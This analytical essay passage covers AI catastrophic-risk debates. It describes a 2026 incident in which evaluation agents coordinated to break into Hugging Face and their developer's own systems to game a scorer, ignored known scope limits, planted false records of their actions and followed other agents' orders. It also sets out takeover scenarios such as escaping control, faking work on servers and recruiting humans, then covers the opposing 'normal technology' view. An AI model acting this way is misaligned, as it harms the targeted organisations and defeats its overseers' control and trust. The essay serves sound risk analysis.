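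This work led agents to attack Hugging Face in search of data that might show how the scorer operated. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it get private data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon about 700 agents had joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the whole period, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

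Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
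| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think learning to trick the scorer mattered more. In both accounts, the agents acted to pass the test.

The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. By then its agents were working their way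 into its own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of computers there. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it connected the activity in its own systems to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Misalignment or a badly run test

Much of the evidence suggests that the test was badly run. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents with a solvable task mostly worked on it instead of discussing it there.

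OpenAI had also run these evaluations without its best defences. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

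The company also missed earlier warnings, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July, although its incident managers hadn't understood what the board was.

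Weak containment let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. They knew they had permission to attack only the practice target, and several wrote this down before attacking Hugging Face anyway. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so.

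Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was kept and copied it. It earned a reward, which made similar conduct more likely in future. The camp expects training to go wrong in this way. OpenAI calls the evaluation incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events, but cheating had already been increasing during training, before the evaluations began.

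Other details don't clearly favour either reading. Some agents crashed their own runs in experiments that could only help others, which a system with a strong drive to survive would not do. But they did it for a "collective" that nobody had asked them to serve. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and the agents often treated messages from one another as orders. One agent stopped because Hugging Face was not its target, then carried on when another wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes.

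The evidence on deception is also mixed. In at least 96 transcripts, agents planted false records of their own actions. The false records that the investigators found were small trials meant for the imaginary examiner. There was little sign that agents wanted to fool people, though a few gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). So the models' ethical training still had some effect, but it rarely stopped them.

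Our knowledge of the agents' motives depends heavily on AI analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which may have made the agents look better-intentioned than they were. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the most important questions.

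I think there was more than one cause, since OpenAI itself lists four patterns of misalignment as well as its own missing safeguards.

### How close it came to a takeover attempt

According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued in his Toronto lectures that the incident followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

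He is right about the route. The agents found one another, divided up the work, gained access to system after system and eventually had administrator control of a cluster that supported their own tests. Some also began collecting access and credentials without regard to their tasks, because these might be useful later, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The effort was far out of proportion to the goal, since hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn about a marking script.

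But without the two missing elements, such an event is not a takeover. Controlling a government would do little to help an agent get a pass mark. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents reported the loss to the message board, and one concluded that a service it had been using was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Agents that saw people as opponents would probably have reacted differently. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

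This is less reassuring than it seems, because hardly anyone tried to stop the agents at the height of the attack. We can therefore infer little from the incident about how they would have treated a person who got in the way of a goal they still thought they could reach. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

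### Other incidents in 2026

After checking its own record, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so faulty set-up explains these incidents better than it explains what happened at OpenAI. A model told to hack a practice target may still be following instructions when it hits a real one by mistake. The case for misalignment would depend on whether the models carried on after realising that the targets were real.

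The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a fully simulated hacking task with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, through software those targets relied on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the safeguards were off, neither figure predicts what a customer would see. The difference between the models is more worrying, but the institute counted completed attacks, so Astra may have been more willing to attack or just better at finishing.

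OpenAI's containment failed again after the company had strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The harm was trivial, but the second failure makes it harder to blame July's break-in on one neglected test.

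Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. That could mean anything from editing a file without permission to another break-in, so we can infer little from it about the model's goals. It does suggest that OpenAI could not get a leading model to respect limits in time for a launch, a conclusion the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid. A sceptic can reply that the tests worked, because OpenAI found the problem before release.

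### Whether training can remove the behaviour

The best evidence against the camp is that developers can often train bad behaviour away once they have identified it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason through a short set of rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models' reasoning also referred more often to being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

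AI can now do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them one failure at a time to correct. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). The automated researchers found methods that significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability. The methods also worked on a benchmark held back for testing, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

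That success counts against the idea that misbehaviour is bound to survive training. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already understood and could measure with public benchmarks. OpenAI had no such benchmark for hundreds of agents organising themselves on a secret message board, because it didn't know to look for that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, on tasks whose results are hard to check, research by AI could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

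The laboratories have also rated the danger from their existing models as low. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and METR, which reviewed the report, broadly agreed. The rating concerns the risk of contributing to a catastrophe, so the break-ins of 2026 don't contradict it. It depended partly on Claude Opus 4's limited abilities, and newer models can do much more.

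OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping, which addresses one of the main causes of the July attack. Christiano warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Interviewed by Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he still expected such repairs and better grading to help for the next few generations of models. He doubted that any single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. That leaves open how well several approaches might work together.

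## The harms the camp fears

Fear of an AI takeover sets the camp apart, but its members also fear extinction, a slow loss of human influence, dictatorship, engineered plagues and war. These harms have different causes, so preventing one may do nothing to prevent another. For example, making AI obey people would prevent a takeover, but it might not stop a dictator, who would want obedient AI.

### Christiano's account of a takeover

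In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano described how a sudden AI takeover might happen. By a takeover, he means that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

He asks what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 had the same kind of training failure that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. These more capable agents might come to see people as the main obstacle, and would then want them distracted and their computers compromised. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he thinks such an AI could take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each gain would make the next easier, until people had no power left.

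Paul Christiano expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. AI would also have the advantage of numbers and speed, since he thinks billions of systems could exist within four years, all thinking much faster than people. The evidence is far stronger for hacking than for the rest. AI agents have already broken into real companies, but there is no comparable case of one seizing a fleet of drones. In an October BetaKit interview, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said that the incidents so far had caused only "very small-scale harms".

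The obvious response is to switch the AI off. Christiano gives several reasons why this would be harder with a more capable system than it was with OpenAI's agents in July:

- **Noticing the problem.** He expects people to lose track of large parts of AI development and to rely on AI to check other AI.
- **Agreeing to act.** Any company or country that shut down its AI would put itself at a disadvantage against those that didn't. BetaKit reports his further point that AI could disrupt people's efforts to agree on a joint shutdown.
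- **Keeping it off.** If a laboratory built a very powerful model and then held it back, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal it.

Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to go quite that fast, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. El Diario de Sonora left out the condition and reported the coin flip as his overall forecast.

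Paul Christiano sees a high risk within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers don't slow down. His timelines used to be much longer. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

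Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model or record of similar events from which to derive such numbers. Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made much the same point when he criticized a 10% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton as "not grounded on science". Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”: Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) quotes Huang and describes Hinton's reaction to the lectures. Hinton had been warning that AI might surpass people within ten years, and he found Christiano's talk of 18 months "terrifying". Hinton got the shorter date from Christiano, so his alarm is not independent evidence for it.

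Zvi finds Christiano's account persuasive overall, but he suggests several ways a cheating incident might end before it became a takeover. The AI could lose interest once it got its reward, it could decide that a takeover was too risky, or people could notice before the damage was irreversible. But a system that had cheated to get a high score might also want to stop people from correcting it, which could give it a reason to keep gaining control.

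### Whether human-level AI would be enough

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run many copies of it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

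Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They would have no bodies on Earth, but they could pay, persuade or threaten people here to act for them. The AIs' hardest task would be to find somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off. Human allies might rent property for them in their own names, or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake the work it expected of them. From there they could gather money, equipment and access to other computers until they were strong enough to fight openly. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in a revolution can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

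The headcount depends heavily on what each copy costs to run. If the true cost were 100 times Karnofsky's estimate, the same computing power would support a few million workers, enough for a huge company but not for a rival civilisation. He also openly assumes that the AIs are hostile and work together, and leaves the question of motive to later essays. His argument therefore shows that a very large number of hostile, cooperating AIs would be dangerous, which most people would grant, but not that anybody will create them.

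### Attacks by people who have AI's help

People could also do enormous harm with AI that obeys them. For example, someone who wants to kill many people could use a capable model to get the expertise they lack to make a pathogen. The model would not need to be superintelligent or have misaligned goals.

For years, experts were reassured that making biological weapons takes hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from books. 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026) describes a test of practical troubleshooting in which AI models scored 45% and leading virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. Scientists have also used AI to design genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses worked when built. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange thinks that AI gives more dangerous help to groups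 with some existing ability than to amateurs. That is plausible, because beginners still have to carry out the advice they get. The troubleshooting test is better evidence of what models know than of how many more people could now mount an attack.

Attacks on computers need fewer physical steps. In an article excerpted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund warned in May 2026 that AI was increasing cyber threats to the financial system. They said extreme losses from a cyber incident could leave financial firms short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Such a crisis would be very serious but far short of extinction. In the camp's worst scenarios, hacking is usually a way to gain control of something else, such as a power grid.

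### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that who controls a superintelligence matters less than how much power it confers. Even a perfectly obedient one could speed up science until somebody discovered a "recipe for ruin". By this he means simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. The knowledge would be just as dangerous whether the AI discovered it for itself or for a customer.

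How dangerous a recipe is depends on the state of the world when someone uses it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would threaten a country less if it had built an effective shield first. The order in which people make discoveries therefore matters, and a superintelligence that developed defences early could make the world safer. Nielsen is most worried about what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against them might be to suppress the branch of science that led to them.

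Nobody knows whether dominant recipes exist. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin eventually if science continues under present institutions, but he admits that this rests largely on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find it easier to believe than economists do because they have a better sense of what may remain undiscovered in the physical world. He also recognizes that the claim is hard to prove, because if he could describe a route to disaster in detail today, finding it would not require superhuman intelligence.

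Nielsen's historical example is Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, who declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can overlook a terrible possibility. But Nielsen acknowledges that the bomb doesn't meet his definition of a recipe for ruin, because it took the resources of a state to build. His argument is most useful as a warning to anyone who thinks solving alignment would be enough, because an aligned AI would do what its user wanted, and some users want to do harm.

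### Rule by a few

Obedient AI would also help people who want to seize power. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, leak or strike. With sufficiently capable AI, a small group could do without them. The group would first gain control of the best systems and make them loyal to itself, then use them to run the police, the army and the economy, so that refusing to cooperate would give other people little leverage.

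In an interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AIs in future "does not need humans". He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten artificial minds decide almost everything. Their owners would rule if these minds obeyed them, but if the minds disobeyed because nobody had solved alignment, the AIs would take over. Better alignment would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make a dictatorship easier.

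Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought thinks an elite could concentrate power without a coup. As 80,000 Hours summarises her view, elections, courts and public pressure could formally survive but have less and less effect on an elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. She thinks almost nobody wants this outcome, but that we may be unable to prevent it.

### Gradual disempowerment

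*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that people could lose power even if no group tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI becomes cheaper and better in each of these roles, that need weakens, and organisations that still rely on people lose out to those that don't. A government that gets its money from AI companies rather than from wages has less reason to care what voters want, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence how they vote.

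These changes reinforce one another, because whoever gains economically can use the money to influence laws and culture. The title of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025) distinguishes this from the sudden scenario. Every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked, and people might never realise that they had to resist.

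The weakest part of the argument is the step from losing work to losing political power. Pensioners don't work, yet the law protects their incomes and politicians compete for their votes. Citizens could vote to tax AI companies or to acquire a share in them. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their experience may be a poor guide to a country that no longer needs human workers. Voters would also have to act while they still had enough influence to insist on these measures.

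### War over the race

Rendall and colleagues explain how competition to build superintelligence could cause a war before anyone had built it. A government that believes a rival is about to gain lasting dominance has a reason to attack first, even if it is wrong. Misjudgements are likely because states cannot count an AI model's abilities as they can count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its computers. Faster weapons would leave less time to think, and governments might let software decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

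The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a state could use to protect its nuclear forces. According to 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also think that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, but that it could lead states to adopt riskier postures and shorten their response times. A frightened government might therefore launch a first strike in the mistaken belief that it would gain something. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the former White House official Julian Gewirtz says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has already sharpened Beijing's concern about American cyber capabilities.

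### Extinction as a side effect

In the camp's bleakest scenario, an AI kills everyone without setting out to. It gains control, then expands its power stations, factories and data centres until the Earth can no longer support human life. People have driven many species extinct in this way by clearing land for farms. The AI would need to be too powerful for people to stop, and its goals would have to give almost no weight to human survival.

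Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the danger in their book with a fictional AI called Sable, whose developers give it a large set of maths problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers rather than words, thinks as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips, and subtly influences its own training. It escapes, and a global pandemic follows in several waves.

Current models lack some of those abilities, so a sceptic could say that the story depends on invented technology. When staff at 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video, they changed the abilities so that Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. They concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. This answers the objection about technology, but a story with many steps can sound convincing even when each step makes the whole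 less likely.

The table compares the six harms.

| Harm | Who stresses it | Needs superintelligence? | Needs misaligned goals? | Needs hostile humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI takeover | Christiano, Karnofsky | Perhaps not, if there are enough human-level copies | Yes | No, though human allies would help |
| Extinction as a side effect | Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably | Yes | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit, Duvenaud | No | No | No |
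| Seizure of power by a few | Kokotajlo, Hadshar | No | No, the AI must obey them | Usually, though Hadshar thinks it could happen without a coup |
| Biological and cyber attacks | Moulange, Nielsen | No, though it could make them much worse | No | Yes, apart from accidents |
| War over the race | Rendall and colleagues | No, expecting it may be enough | No | Rival states, which may be frightened rather than aggressive |

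### From intelligence to physical power

The takeover and extinction scenarios depend on AI turning good plans into control of the physical world. Critics often ask exactly how it would do this. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman compared the problem to chess. Great players build up a strong position and later convert it into captures, even if we can't predict their moves. He argued that we can likewise judge how promising hacking, controlling robots or bargaining with human factions would be for an AI without knowing which software flaw it would use. That is a fair answer, but even the best chess player loses from a bad enough position, and we can't learn from the comparison how strong the AI's position would be.

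Nielsen takes seriously the objection that scientific progress depends on more than intelligence. Scientists also have to observe the world, sometimes for long periods, and "an army of super-Einsteins may help surprisingly little" if they are all waiting for results. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. Such bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI invents a decisive weapon within days.

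The difficulty of doing new science is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could gain power through people, since hiring someone requires no new science. As a small example, Jack Clark of Anthropic suggests on his website that an AI might pay people to wear gloves like one Meta has developed, which records what a hand feels and how it moves, to gather data from the physical world.

An AI that relied on people to run the power stations and make the chips could not survive killing them all until it had robots to replace them. Suppose it started with a million robots able to do any manual job and needed a billion. That takes about ten doublings, which would last ten years if the number doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Extinction overnight is therefore hard to believe unless people have already built the robots. A takeover could come much sooner, because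 an AI could depend on the people it controlled, as rulers always have.

### Whether defenders would have comparable AI

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, those systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't help if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against us, because then only the total strength of each side would matter. But AIs with different makers could also have different goals from each other. Each would then risk another ending up in charge, and might do better by reporting a plot against humans than by joining it.

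Copies of one model would probably make poor guards, since none of the agents in the July attack is known to have alerted a human. Defenders would do better with AI from several developers, though models trained in similar ways might share faults.

The speed of progress matters more than the number of developers. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six months behind the best American ones, which would normally leave several parties with comparable AI. Christiano thinks ten years of AI progress could happen in one. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the old rate, and a defender that had kept up until then might suddenly be helpless. If progress doesn't accelerate that much, defenders should have the advantage, because they would start with most of the world's chips and money and all of its armies.

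### How much less likely extinction is

Extinction must be less likely than some of the lesser disasters, because it requires more to go wrong. Karnofsky, who greatly fears AI, considers civilisation robust and notes that it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. A terrible pandemic or a banking collapse would probably leave survivors, whereas an AI with lasting control of the planet could hunt survivors down or leave them nowhere to live. This makes a takeover a more credible route to extinction than a terrorist attack.

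People might survive an AI takeover. An AI that controlled the whole planet would need very few of its resources to keep them alive, so it might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect current training methods to produce even that much concern. Christiano was less pessimistic in April 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. On those figures, about half of takeovers would not kill most people. In the Toronto lectures he gave no such breakdown, but called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. He added that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died, so someone who doubts only that a takeover would lead to extinction would still have reason to fear a permanent loss of freedom.

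## How the camp differs from those who see AI as a tool

Every takeover scenario assumes that very capable AI will end up with power of its own. People who see AI as a tool reject that assumption, and the most careful of them do so without claiming that AI will stay weak. The fullest statement of their case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people remained in charge. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", which is both a prediction and a recommendation. They admit that they don't know what will follow the advanced AI they describe, so they don't claim that people will always control AI.

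### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Only invention can happen as fast as laboratory research. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they had reorganised their factories around production lines. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours.

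AI also progresses more slowly where mistakes can kill people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

One of the essay's examples also helps the camp's case. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, where the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why cautious institutions are slow to adopt complex models. But hospitals were already using the tool when its failure came to light, so institutions aren't always cautious before they adopt a model.

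Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, he disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. He argues that people had to reorganise factories to make good use of electricity, but AI that learned as well as a person could move into an existing job much as a new employee does. He adds that an intelligence explosion would need very few adopters, because an AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, even if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt it.

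In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the real bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This argument is convincing for a drug trial, which has to wait for patients to respond, but much less so for breaking into a computer. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They meant human attackers, but the same is true of an AI that turns on its operators. Slow adoption is therefore only weak evidence against a takeover, though it is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment.

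### Capability and power

The second part of the argument is that capability is not the same as power. A brilliant adviser can do little alone without passwords, money or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a loss of control either by stopping capable systems from gaining power or by making sure that powerful systems have good goals. The camp doubts that the first approach will work and concentrates on the second, while Narayanan and Kapoor do the opposite.

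Narayanan and Kapoor also think "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools would make them look superintelligent to those ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's moves, but they think few important tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

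Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit comes from chance rather than biology. They think elections and wars are partly random, so beyond a certain point more computation barely improves a forecast. One merit of their prediction is that a forecasting tournament could refute it. But AI wouldn't have to beat people at everything to take over. A system no more persuasive than a good salesman could still talk to a million people at once, and Holden Karnofsky's argument requires only copies of a human-level AI.

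### Control without alignment

Debates about control often concentrate on two extremes, trusting an AI's values or having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in what lies between them, much of which engineers already use:

- **Least privilege:** a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- **Monitoring and audits:** people check a system before use and intervene when it behaves unexpectedly.
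- **Circuit breakers:** software halts operations at a preset limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.
- **Reversible actions:** people can undo what the system has done.
- **Layered oversight:** a simpler, more reliable AI supervises a more capable one.

They expect more and more human work to be this kind of supervision. In their 2025 guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

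Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research could tell us. An asteroid called YR4 shows how this can happen. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put nuclear war in this category, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Alexander objects to setting speculative risks aside as a category. The asteroid example supports his view, because astronomers had seven years to find out. If superintelligence might arrive before the research is finished, we would have to decide what to do without its results.

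Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad systems to fail early. If a robot ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to run. This addresses the fear of machines that take instructions too literally, but not the fear of a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. They consider such deception an engineering problem. Developers can, as they point out, examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for lies, but neither method is reliable yet.

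The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is awkward for both sides. Proper isolation and monitoring were missing, and these are the kind of safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But OpenAI had the money and expertise to use them and didn't. The attack also came from a test that ran mainly on a model the company never meant to release, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They could reply that running thousands of agents that can reach the internet amounts to deployment. If so, laboratories need outside supervision before they release anything, and an approach that concentrates on how customers use AI will miss some of the danger.

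### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Their example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether it came from a marketer or a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which is limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. If everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In their 2026 essay, they add that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can gain a delay of a few months at most.

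"AI as Normal Technology" describes a dilemma created by the disagreement between the two camps. Releasing models openly helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Concentrating AI in a few hands would help contain a superintelligence, but would make abuse of power and single points of failure more likely. The paper expresses doubt that a compromise would work.

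The camp answers that resilience depends on people still being in control after the damage is done. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but humanity couldn't recover from a takeover if the AI prevented it. A few months' delay is also more useful if AI is improving very quickly. Neither point shows that restrictions would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

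### Models as cultural technology

A second version of the tool view comes from the academics Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that it is a mistake to see large AI models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers but has no goals of its own. On this view, a language model does something similar with text and is no more likely to rebel than a library is. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi also criticise writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

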